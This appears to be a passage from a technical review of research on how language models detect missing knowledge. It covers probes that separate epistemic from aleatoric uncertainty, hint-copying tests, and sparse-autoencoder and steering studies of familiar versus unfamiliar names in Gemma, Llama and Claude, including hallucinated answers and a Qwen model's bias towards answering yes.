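| The country where Vänern is | 2.5 bits | 0.1 bits | Epistemic | One right answer, which the small model lacks |
| The word after "Vänern is" | 2.5 bits | 2.5 bits | Aleatoric-like | Many good continuations |
| An obscure person's date of death | 2.5 bits | 2.5 bits | Aleatoric-like | One right answer, which both models lack |
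| A verb in a memorised quotation | 2.5 bits | 0.1 bits | Epistemic | Many verbs would fit |

Ahdritz and colleagues call the second class a catch-all for this reason. A larger model used as the answer key would contain more facts, which should reduce errors like the one in the third row. But it might also memorise more text, and it would use subtler patterns, such as archaic verb forms, that people may not recognise as predictable.

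Probes trained on labels from LLaMA 30B scored only a few points lower when tested on labels from LLaMA 65B, so they don't depend on the peculiarities of one large model. But the two models learned from similar data and probably lack many of the same facts, so we can't use their agreement to estimate how many labels are wrong.

### Knowable and known

The small model is unsure at every token in these experiments, so the probe only has to recognise contexts that have a single right continuation. It doesn't have to distinguish facts the model knows from facts it doesn't. It might recognise these contexts by detecting that a date, a surname or a technical term comes next. Similarly, a person who has never heard of Vänern can tell that "Vänern is the largest lake in ___" has a fixed answer without checking whether they know it. This is consistent with the paper's conclusion that models "know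 what is *knowable*".

The output still doesn't show how knowable the continuation is. A calibrated model's entropy is, on average, the sum of its missing knowledge and the openness of the text. The entropy can be computed directly from the output, so subtracting an estimate of the openness gives the missing knowledge. If the output has an entropy of 2.5 bits and a probe estimates that the context has only one right continuation, the model lacks about 2.5 bits of knowledge. Combining the probe with the output entropy can therefore identify missing knowledge even if the network has no internal signal for it.

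Some evidence suggests that simple cues account for part of the probes' success. On Pythia, probes already did well on the hidden states of the first layer, where the network has combined information from earlier tokens but done little else. The researchers treat those scores as a loose upper limit on what shallow cues could achieve. Probes on the middle layers did better, so later processing also contributes to their success.

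Probes also worked on a barely trained model. A linear probe on the last layer of Pythia 1.4B scored 0.91 after 9,000 of the model's 143,000 training steps, compared with 0.86 for the finished model. The early version must have learned far fewer facts, but it could already have learned where names and dates go. Another explanation, from Ahdritz and colleagues, is that a weaker model is unsure about more of the obvious facts, which are easier to classify. On code, the early version's probe scored only 0.57, compared with 0.75 for the finished model's, so it seems to have relied more on cues specific to Wikipedia.

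The LLaMA probes worked well on code and foreign-language text, where a rule about English surnames would be useless. This is the strongest evidence that the probes don't rely on simple cues. The researchers say it suggests that the models may represent epistemic uncertainty directly, but add, "We're not sure what's going on here!" A more general rule could also carry over to code, which contains numbers and identifiers that resemble dates and names in prose.

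The paper doesn't report training a probe on an unrelated model's hidden states for the same tokens, which would be a useful control. Seo and colleagues' tiny sentence encoder predicted much of Llama's success on questions, and a similar encoder might predict much of this label too. If it did, the information the original probe uses would be mostly about the text.

### Offering the model a hint

Training the probes requires a larger model, so this method doesn't work for the largest model available. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore designed a second method that requires no training. They give the model a possible answer and measure how readily the model copies it. A model that lacks a fact should copy the answer, while a model that expects many continuations should mostly ignore it.

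They first checked that a network could learn this behaviour by training a model with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions. Each had a marker, an identifying number and an answer of 0 or 1. The marker showed whether the question always had the same answer or got a new random one each time. The training examples sometimes included the same question twice.

Without a hint, the best prediction for an unfamiliar question is 50–50, whether its answer is fixed or random, with a loss of 1 bit. If the answer is fixed and appears earlier in the context, copying it reduces the loss to zero. But if the answers are random, a model that assigns 90% probability to the earlier answer has an average loss of 1.74 bits. Consistent with these losses, the trained model copied hints for fixed-answer questions, even when the hint was wrong, and kept its prediction at about 50–50 for random-answer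 questions.

To test a real model, the researchers take its most probable next tokens and try each as a hint. They write the original text with the hint added, insert a special token that marks the start of a new document, and repeat the original text without the hint. They then record the entropy of the model's next prediction. Their blog post gives an illustration with made-up probabilities:

| Hint for "Vänern is the largest lake in ___" | Sweden | Norway | Europe | Entropy |
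|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.52 bits |
| Sweden | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 bits |
| Norway | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.57 bits |
| Europe | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.57 bits |

The score is the lowest entropy that any hint produces, which is 0.57 bits here. A low score means the model copied at least one hint, which suggests that its uncertainty was epistemic. The false hint "Norway" works as well as the true one, so the test shows that the model is open to correction but doesn't show which answer is correct.

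On the same Wikipedia labels, the test had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's own entropy. The test's AUROC fell to 0.61 for LLaMA 30B, which is discouraging because the method was meant for models that have no larger version. For three Pythia models it was 0.53 or 0.54, no better than their own entropy, because Pythia tended to copy the hint regardless of the text.

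These scores are much lower than the probes', but they measure the model's behavior. The model can only copy selectively if something in its computation differs between the two kinds of text. That difference need not represent uncertainty, though, since names might just be easier to copy than ordinary verbs.

Ordinary training text also teaches models to copy for reasons unrelated to missing facts. Web pages quote each other and repeat themselves, so a passage that starts to repeat is likely to continue the same way. Vaidya and colleagues found that GPT-2 could reproduce a repeated passage almost perfectly, including its open-ended parts. The document marker is meant to prevent this by making the two copies look like independent texts. In one comparison with LLaMA 7B, removing the marker lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. Pythia's vocabulary has a marker only for the end of a text, which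 the researchers suspect partly explains its failure.

Some of the test's apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. For example, a biography of Anastas Ngjela breaks off in what seems to be his date of death. LLaMA 30B's prediction was uncertain, so the label was "aleatoric-like", but LLaMA 7B copied the hints as if the answer were a fixed fact. A date of death is a fixed fact, so the test was arguably right. Ahdritz and colleagues say that the test often fails where the large model lacks knowledge, so its true accuracy could be somewhat higher than the published figures.

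### Training a model to use the hint

Johnson and colleagues use the same idea but build the hint into training. They train a model to predict pairs of answers, with the first answer serving as a hint for the second. A well-trained model copies the first answer only when that answer contains information the model lacked.

They turn this into a confidence score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by dividing the model's original probability by its probability after seeing the same answer:

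$$C(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x,\ \text{first answer}=y)}$$

They tested it on a language model with 19 million parameters, which they trained on statements about the digits of π. The statements were always true but varied in content and wording. Early digits came up more often than later ones, so the model learned the early ones and had to guess the rest. The probabilities below are calculated from the logarithms in the paper.

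| Digit | Answer | Probability at first | Probability after the hint | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236th (learned) | That's eight | 5.7% | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| 2,506th (not learned) | That's an even number | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| 2,506th (not learned) | That's spelled S E V E N | 0.22% | 2.4% | 0.09 |

"That's eight" has a probability of only 5.7% because there are many other true things to say about the digit. Its confidence score is 1.0 because the hint doesn't make it any more likely. The other two scores are close to the chance that each statement is true of an unknown digit, which is about a half for "even" and a tenth for "seven".

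The score also sets a limit on how often the model is wrong. Write $P$ for the true probability of the answer, which varies among prompts that the model can't tell apart. A model that is calibrated on pairs gives the answer a probability of $\mathbb{E}[P]$ at first, and $\mathbb{E}[P^2]/\mathbb{E}[P]$ after seeing it once. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$C=\frac{\mathbb{E}[P]^2}{\mathbb{E}[P^2]}\;\le\;\Pr(P>0)$$

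So there is at most a $1-C$ chance that nobody with the relevant knowledge would give that answer. When Johnson and colleagues grouped the model's statements about the first 3,000 digits by confidence, the share of false statements was usually slightly below this limit. Compared with filtering by probability or by how many samples had the same meaning, filtering by confidence left a similar or smaller share of false statements.

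The guarantee depends on calibration over pairs of whole answers, which is hard to achieve. Some malformed statements got confidence scores in the thousands, although a calibrated model's score cannot exceed 1. The researchers recommend discarding answers with scores far from 1 in either direction.

The pair method avoids both of the main problems with a larger model's labels. It measures the knowledge missing from the model being tested, and it doesn't need another model with more knowledge. But the language experiment used a tiny model and artificial sentences, and no one seems to have trained a large language model this way on ordinary text.

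### Newer models and other labels

Research since 2024 has extended parts of this work, but no one seems to have repeated the larger-model labelling on current models. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) averages over several versions of a model to estimate each token's aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from open-ended text, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. In Google's Gemma-2B-it and other models, the aleatoric estimate was more closely related to prediction entropy, and the epistemic estimate to the loss. This fits the view that entropy in running text mostly reflects how open-ended the text is.

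*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) studies questions rather than running text. It trains a probe to detect ambiguous medical questions from a model's hidden states before the model answers. The probe learns from labels that mark whether each question is ambiguous, so it doesn't need a larger model. This probe, too, measures a property of the text.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) challenges methods that infer ambiguity from how much a model's answers vary. For example, "Who won the championship in 2024?" is ambiguous, but a model that always interprets it as a question about football may give the same answer every time. The paper proposes counting a question's plausible interpretations instead of comparing answers. The same problem could affect labels from a larger model, because that model might assign high probability to one continuation only because it fails to account for the others.

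Researchers can also create labels by making a model worse. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) alters a model so that it becomes unsure about easy questions, trains a linear probe to predict which ones the altered model gets right, and then applies the probe to the original model on hard questions. This would work for the largest models, but it assumes that artificial ignorance looks like real ignorance in the hidden states. The labels also only show whether an answer was correct, so they can't separate missing facts from open-ended text.

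Ahdritz and colleagues tried to build a dataset of prompts whose openness was known in advance. They used Wikidata, a database of facts, to pair prompts that have one right answer, such as "Stockholm is located in ___", with prompts that have many, such as "Sweden is home to ___". They abandoned the dataset because they couldn't make the prompts varied enough and the models didn't respond to them as expected. The newer benchmark *ProbabilityBench* (2026) also evaluates models in cases where the exact uncertainty is known.

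### Human answers as labels

People's answers could in principle replace the larger model. If several people who know the facts continue a text independently, how much they agree shows how open the text is, and no model's blind spots affect the result. Johnson and colleagues used this approach successfully on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. Their best model, trained on pairs of human labels, estimated its average squared error at 0.054, close to the actual 0.052. A group of eight ordinary networks estimated theirs at 0.014, when it was actually 0.053. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach from pairs to any number of independent labels per example, and also tests it on images.

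Photographs suit this method because everyone who labels one can see what it shows. With text, readers often don't know the relevant fact, and their guesses differ from what writers wrote, so labels based on those guesses would mark some predictable text as open-ended.

The number of human answers needed is another obstacle. The Wikipedia articles in the Harvard experiment contain about 18.5 million tokens, so collecting 40 answers for each token, as in the Provo Corpus, would take 740 million answers. A probe needs far fewer examples, but useful ones are rare, and finding them would still require using a model to identify where its predictions are uncertain.

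Human judgment would be more useful for checking a larger model's labels than for replacing them. People could judge whether the text has one right continuation, looking up the fact if necessary, instead of guessing the next word. A reader who doesn't know when Anastas Ngjela died can still see that only one date is correct, which LLaMA 30B's label doesn't reflect. A few thousand such checks would let us estimate how many "aleatoric-like" tokens are really facts that both models lack. Readers would be less reliable on idioms and fine points of wording, where the larger model may have learned a regularity that they don't notice.

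## Internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

Names are useful for looking for a signal of missing knowledge, because a model asked about an unfamiliar person has no facts to draw on and must either decline to answer or make something up. Experiments on names also go further than the probes on running text by changing the hidden states and checking whether the model's answers change too.

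### Rewriting a hidden state as a few features

In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, each hidden state has 2,304 numbers, and a single one of them seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite the hidden state as a sum of a few features, drawn from a much larger learned set. Each feature $j$ has a fixed direction $d_j$ and an activation $a_j$, which is zero for most features on most tokens:

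$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction error and the number of active features. For example, the two-number state (3, 4) needs two active features if the only directions available are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the autoencoder also learns the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can represent the same state with one feature, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Training does not specify what the features mean, so researchers infer this from the text that activates them.

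Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

In the example, setting $\alpha$ to 2 raises the feature's activation from 5 to 7. The later layers then run on the changed state, so steering, unlike a probe, can show whether they respond to that direction.

### Features that respond to names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took the names of about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They had Gemma 2 base models complete statements about each one's attributes, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

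They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. A feature's separation score for unknown names is the share of unknown names that activate it minus the share of known names that do. For example, a feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.7. To find general features, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that scored 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs would rank below one that scored 0.5 on all four.

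The general features were concentrated in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The best known-name feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*. The best unknown-name feature responds to the misspelt "Michael Joordan", to "20 Angry Men", and to "Wilson Brown", an invented player.

As a check, the researchers tried 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

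| Share of titles that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the known-name feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| the unknown-name feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction for all three models, but in both Gemma models the unknown-name feature missed nearly half of the titles. Some titles may be phrases the models had seen before, which would make this test harder than one with invented people.

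The features might respond only to how predictable the name's tokens are, since famous names are easier to complete. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on web text and found correlations of at most 0.07 between a feature's activation and the probability of the token. This is weak evidence against that explanation for the known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B, because the feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens. Even if those tokens were one standard deviation more predictable than average, the correlation between whether the feature is active and predictability would be only about 0.08. The unknown-name feature in the same model had a correlation of zero, which is stronger evidence.

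### Changing the features

The researchers next tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it already declined to answer. When they raised the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost all 100. As a control, they raised random features by the same amount. Steering could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

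Raising the known-name feature had a much smaller effect, reducing refusals only slightly. In one example, the model normally declines to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it invents an answer when the feature is raised. The researchers also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction. The chat model then declined far less often, which suggests that it normally relies on that direction.

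The effect of steering depends on its strength. For the player Leo Barnhorst, who is unknown to the model, the unsteered answer was "Berlin, Germany". At a strength of 200, the model responded that it had no access to such information, and at 1,100 it produced the garbled instruction "Associate the player Leo Barnhart with the sport of baseball". The main experiments used strengths of 400 to 550, which add a vector about twice as long as the hidden state.

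Part of the effect may come from attention. When Gemma recalls a fact, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these later heads promote words such as "Clippers" and "NBA". Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to the name even for known players, and raising the known-name feature increased it.

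The unknown-name feature could plausibly block recall this way, since heads that don't attend to the name can't fetch facts about it. However, the experiment doesn't show that the lost attention makes the chat model decline to answer, because a model that can't fetch a fact could also guess.

The features also slightly affected the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know the player …?", Gemma 2 2B tended towards yes even for unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature on known names made yes less likely, and raising the known-name feature on unknown names made it more likely.

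### From pretraining to declining

Google trained the autoencoders on the base model's hidden states, yet the features found with them also change how often the chat model declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that pretraining creates a signal for familiar names and that later training connects it to declining. This makes sense because a signal for whether the model can recall facts about a name helps it predict text, while saying "I don't know" is useful mainly in an assistant.

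An autoencoder trained on the base model is designed to describe that model's hidden states, so it could easily miss features that appear only after chat training. The experiment shows that a signal already present in the base model can affect behaviour learned in chat training, but not how much of that behaviour depends on it.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a sign that later training changes how a model uses such directions. They built a direction for cautious answers from Gemma's output weights, which hardly differed between the base and chat models. Real names scored as more uncertain than invented ones in the base model, but less uncertain in the chat model.

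### How Claude declines by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. The Anthropic researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million learned features, traced which features raised or lowered others, and tested these connections by changing features in the original model. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their examples are successes rather than a random sample.

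When the researchers ran Haiku as a base model and asked it to complete a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, it answered pickleball. As an assistant, it apologised and said it had no reliable record of him. The trace suggests that the chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. The parts of an unfamiliar name activate these features further.

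Features linked to Michael Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "basketball". When the researchers raised the activity of the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Claude output a random sport, sometimes chess. When they lowered it in the Jordan prompt, Claude sometimes output words such as "Hypothetical" instead.

Contrary to this account, raising the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

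### A familiar name without the fact

The same circuit can produce a false answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Several features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, presumably because Karpathy's name was familiar to Claude, and they suppressed its tendency to decline. When the researchers reduced these features' activity enough, Claude declined. It also declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

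A model can recognise a famous name without having learned a particular fact about it, because the name appears in many texts that don't mention the fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that prominence helps models identify an organisation or person much more than it helps them recall a date. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years, compared with fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. The paper suggests that for a model to learn a fact, the fact itself has to appear often enough in the training text.

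In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured recognition and accuracy on the same names in four Polish models. Linear probes separated 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones almost perfectly at every model size. Brzezinka then sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had another model judge the answers.

| Model size (parameters) | Famous athletes with five correct answers | The same under a more lenient standard |
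|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict standard counted answers cut off at 64 tokens as wrong, so it partly measures length and style. But accuracy rose steeply with model size in both columns, while recognition was already close to perfect in the smallest model. Probes for separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes gave inconsistent results.

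Ferrando and colleagues' labels fall somewhere between recognition and knowledge. The "known" label requires at least two correct facts, which is more than recognising a name, but lucky guesses count. Suppose a model knows nothing about a group of songs but has a 20% chance of guessing each of four attributes. It will get at least two right for 18% of the songs, which are then labelled known, and none right for 41%, which are labelled unknown. Songs with one right answer are discarded, so nearly a third of those that remain would have the wrong label. The researchers acknowledge the problem and say they wanted a reasonable division rather than a perfect one. Random mistakes would mostly make the features look worse than they are. A more serious risk is that some names make guessing easier, such as a town name whose spelling reveals its country.

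They also searched for features that predict wrong answers. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, the best one had an AUROC of 0.73 for separating right from wrong answers about films, cities and songs. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. This feature relates more directly to the answer than name recognition does, but it is much less accurate than the probes that detect invented names.

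### Do the features matter at their normal strength?

The large changes in these experiments are a problem because a feature pushed far beyond its usual activation may affect parts of the network that it normally doesn't. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with Ferrando and colleagues' two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They confirmed that both features separate known from unknown names, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75 on held-out names. They then increased the unknown-name feature's activation by different amounts on questions about unknown names.

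| Change to the unknown-name feature | Activation reached | Declined before | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original steering, from the name to the end of the prompt | about 118 | 33.0% | 79.0% |
| Same activation, at the name's last token only | about 117 | 37.0% | 49.0% |
| High but normal activation, at the name's last token only | about 15 | 37.0% | 38.5% |

Without steering, the feature never exceeded 32 on these questions. The original steering works, but it depends on activations several times higher than that. Raising the feature to a value near the top of its usual range made no clear difference.

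Che and Li also copied activations between matched questions. They copied a feature's value from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name, and measured how much of the normal difference in declining to answer this produced. They then copied in the other direction to see how much of the difference disappeared. They tested the two features and a direction made by subtracting the average hidden state for one group of names from the average for the other.

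| Signal | Share produced by copying in the "unknown" value | Share removed by copying in the "known" value |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difference of averages, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference of averages, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The effects of the two features were small enough to be noise. The difference of averages had a much larger effect, which suggests that the models use information about familiarity but neither feature captures much of it. In Llama, the "unknown" value was almost enough to make the model decline, yet replacing it barely helped the model answer. Other parts of the network may carry the same information or compensate for the change.

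In a test of factual recall, Gemma answered more accurately when a question used an entity's common name than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name into the alias question closed almost all of the 11-point gap, but copying only the known-name feature did not narrow it.

These results weaken the claim that Gemma relies on the two published features, but they don't fully contradict the results of Ferrando and colleagues' weight edit. Che and Li changed the features at one token, whereas the weight edit removed a direction from every layer and position. In a separate test, removing a direction for refusing instructions at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. The weight edit may therefore have detected a dependence that changing the features at one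 token would miss. The evidence from the weight edit would be more convincing with a control that removed random directions in the same way.

### Larger and newer models

Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2-billion-parameter model. In Llama, raising the known-name feature did not reduce refusals at all. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for similar features in Qwen3.6-27B. The best one separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81. An ordinary probe reached 0.89, but the difference could be due to chance. Che and Li report that steering with a single feature did not improve that model's calibration.

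Model size alone probably doesn't explain the weaker effects. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered Gemma-4-12B along a single familiarity direction that did not come from an autoencoder. Steering towards "unfamiliar" made the model decline 100% of questions about well-known names, up from 24%. Steering the other way reduced the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero. In Gemma 2 2B, Galeone and colleagues amplified a different autoencoder feature for invented names by up to 50 times without changing how often the model declined. The choice of direction seems to matter at least as much as model size, although strong steering of Gemma-4-12B doesn't show that the direction affects how often the model declines at its normal values.

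Newer models still sometimes treat invented names as real. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of the invented names in its tests. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes one group of models that often declines to answer when given an unfamiliar name and another that always produces a confident biography. Both papers measure only the models' outputs, so the errors could come from a poor internal signal or from training that favours giving an answer.

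Brzezinka's second study offers some evidence that a familiarity signal reflects more than a name's general fame, which another model could judge just as well. It compared probe scores for 1,200 real Polish people and places with how often readers viewed their Polish Wikipedia pages. The correlation averaged 0.57 in Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, but was at most 0.11 in the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models. It was also higher in two models that had received further training on Polish text than in the models they started from (0.28 versus 0.10, and 0.36 versus 0.19). The names and their popularity were the same for every model, so the signal must depend partly on the model's own training. The two later versions had also gone through instruction tuning, so the extra Polish text may not explain the whole increase.

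## When a model's internal evidence and its answer disagree

When a model writes a confident biography of an invented person, it may have no signal that the name is unfamiliar, or it may have one that doesn't affect what it writes. Three 2026 studies investigate the second possibility by comparing a model's probabilities or hidden states with its answers.

### Invented history in classical Chinese

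Chat assistants learn during post-training when to write "I don't know", so they are poor evidence of what pretraining alone produces. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of classical Chinese, with no post-training. They then measured its perplexity on three sets of 92 short prompts.

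| Prompts | Example | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | Emperor Taizong orders Li Jing to attack the Turks | 31.3 |
| Invented events | Emperor Taizong orders Li Jing to attack the Arab Empire | 74.7 |
| Real events with an invented detail | Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying | 132.8 |

Perplexity was 2.39 times as high on invented events as on real ones, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But the model's writing did not show a corresponding increase in doubt. In a separate test, the researchers sampled 30 to 50 answers to each question and counted phrases such as "do not know" and "have not heard". The rate was 8.3% for questions of a kind found in the training texts and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones, such as what the internet is. They call this difference suggestive because it comes from seven stages of a single training run.

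Chen and colleagues attribute the model's more frequent doubt on familiar questions to the conventions of classical writing. An official in these texts may begin a reply with "This foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The phrase expresses humility, and the model learned to use it in familiar exchanges. Unfamiliar questions don't fit the pattern, so the model makes something up. The English GPT-2 models expressed doubt about 4% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. GPT-2 XL, for example, completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". Japanese models trained on Wikipedia and web text almost never expressed doubt.

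We would expect this from log loss, which rewards a base model for writing "I don't know" where writers do. The researchers conclude that expressing ignorance requires explicit training. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, since a base model might learn to express ignorance from texts whose writers say they don't know only when they don't.

### Could unfamiliar wording explain the gap?

In this study, "internal knowledge" means the probability the model gives to the prompt. The researchers did not examine hidden states, and a prompt's probability depends on its wording as well as whether it is true.

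Chen and colleagues found that "fourth year of Zhenguan", a phrase from a real prompt, occurs 1,014 times in the training texts, while the phrase for attacking the Arab Empire never occurs. They take such counts as evidence that the model combines facts instead of reciting memorised sentences. But the counts also show that some invented prompts contain phrases the model had never seen, so unfamiliar wording could explain the higher perplexity. In a prompt of 15 tokens, a perplexity 2.39 times as high amounts to about 19 extra bits. Four unfamiliar tokens could account for all of them if each were about 5 bits more surprising than usual. "The art of flying" is an even stranger phrase, which may be why the third set had the highest perplexity although it named real people and events.

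Perplexity also varied for reasons unrelated to truth. The model's average on a set of ordinary classical prompts was 229, three times its average on invented events. The smallest Japanese model had a perplexity of 252 on real events and 138 on invented ones. With 30 prompts in each set, that reversal could be chance, or the real prompts may have been harder to predict. The ratio of invented-event to real-event perplexity grew with model size in both English and Japanese, which would happen if larger models knew more history or if they knew more about which phrases go together.

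A better test would make false sentences by swapping parts of true ones, such as the enemies of two generals, so that both sets contained the same names and phrases. Without that control, unfamiliar wording could explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

### Yes to all 1,200 questions

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) uses logic questions, which have exact answers. Each prompt lists premises and a conclusion, and asks whether the conclusion follows. The questions cover 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Half the conclusions are valid, and the other half contain a single change that makes them invalid, such as a negation or two swapped nouns. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered yes to all 1,200 questions and so scored 50%.

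A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. To find where the information was lost, the researchers examined the last step before the answer, where the model computes a score for "yes" and a score for "no". The margin, which is the "yes" score minus the "no" score, had an AUROC of 0.89 without a probe, so most of the information reached the output. It didn't affect the answer because the model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above zero, and all 1,200 margins were above zero.

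Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4 and 3.5, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.5 and 2. With a cut-off of zero, the model answers yes to all four, but raising the cut-off to 3 makes every answer correct. Villuri and colleagues chose a cut-off using 29 of the logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The best cut-off was about 2.9, so an answer counted as yes only if "yes" was at least 18 times as probable as "no". This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the cut-off worked equally well, and it requires only knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

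Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, and accuracy was 82% with the examples, while the AUROC of the margin hardly changed. The examples seem to have made the model less likely to answer yes without making it much better at logic.

To see how widespread the problem is, the researchers tested five models with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, 120 combinations in all. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a meaning of their own, such as yes and no, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Accuracy was no better than chance once the average was more than about two standard deviations from zero. Some correlation is inevitable, because the cut-off partly determines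 accuracy. The AUROC of the margin is more informative. It varied much less than accuracy did, so the changes in wording mostly affected how readily the models answered yes.

The problem was far from universal. Phi-3.5-mini got 87–92% right in all 18 of its combinations with meaningful labels, while SmolLM2 ranged from 50% to 71%. The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters as labels, and some larger models attached these letters to the wrong answers. In one case, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an AUROC of 0.03, which means its ranking was almost completely reversed, and moving the cut-off can't fix that.

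| Qwen3 model size (parameters) | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with an adjusted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Adjusting the cut-off made a real difference only for the smallest of these models. The largest did worse when it wrote its answers because 113 of its replies contained neither yes nor no. Picking whichever of the two words had the higher score gave 94.3%, even with the cut-off at zero.

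### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two reasons for wrong answers. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is how much evidence the judge needs before saying yes. Suppose a judge has to decide whether an AI wrote a text. Write $H$ for the share of AI texts that the judge calls AI, and $F$ for the share of human texts that the judge calls AI. Then

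$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

where $d'$ is sensitivity, $c$ is the criterion, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A share of 84% becomes 1, 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes −1. In the table, four invented judges each read 100 AI texts and 100 human texts.

| Judge | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | Sensitivity | Criterion |
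|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84 | 50 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Ben | 50 | 16 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| David | 16 | 50 | −1 | 0.5 |

Anna and Ben are equally good at telling the texts apart, and both get 67% right, but Anna is more inclined to say "AI". Carla can't tell the texts apart. David has the same criterion as Ben but treats signs of human writing as signs of AI. Qwen3-0.6B has a bias like Anna's, but much stronger. Its margins on the logic questions correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.7, but its criterion is so low that it always says yes.

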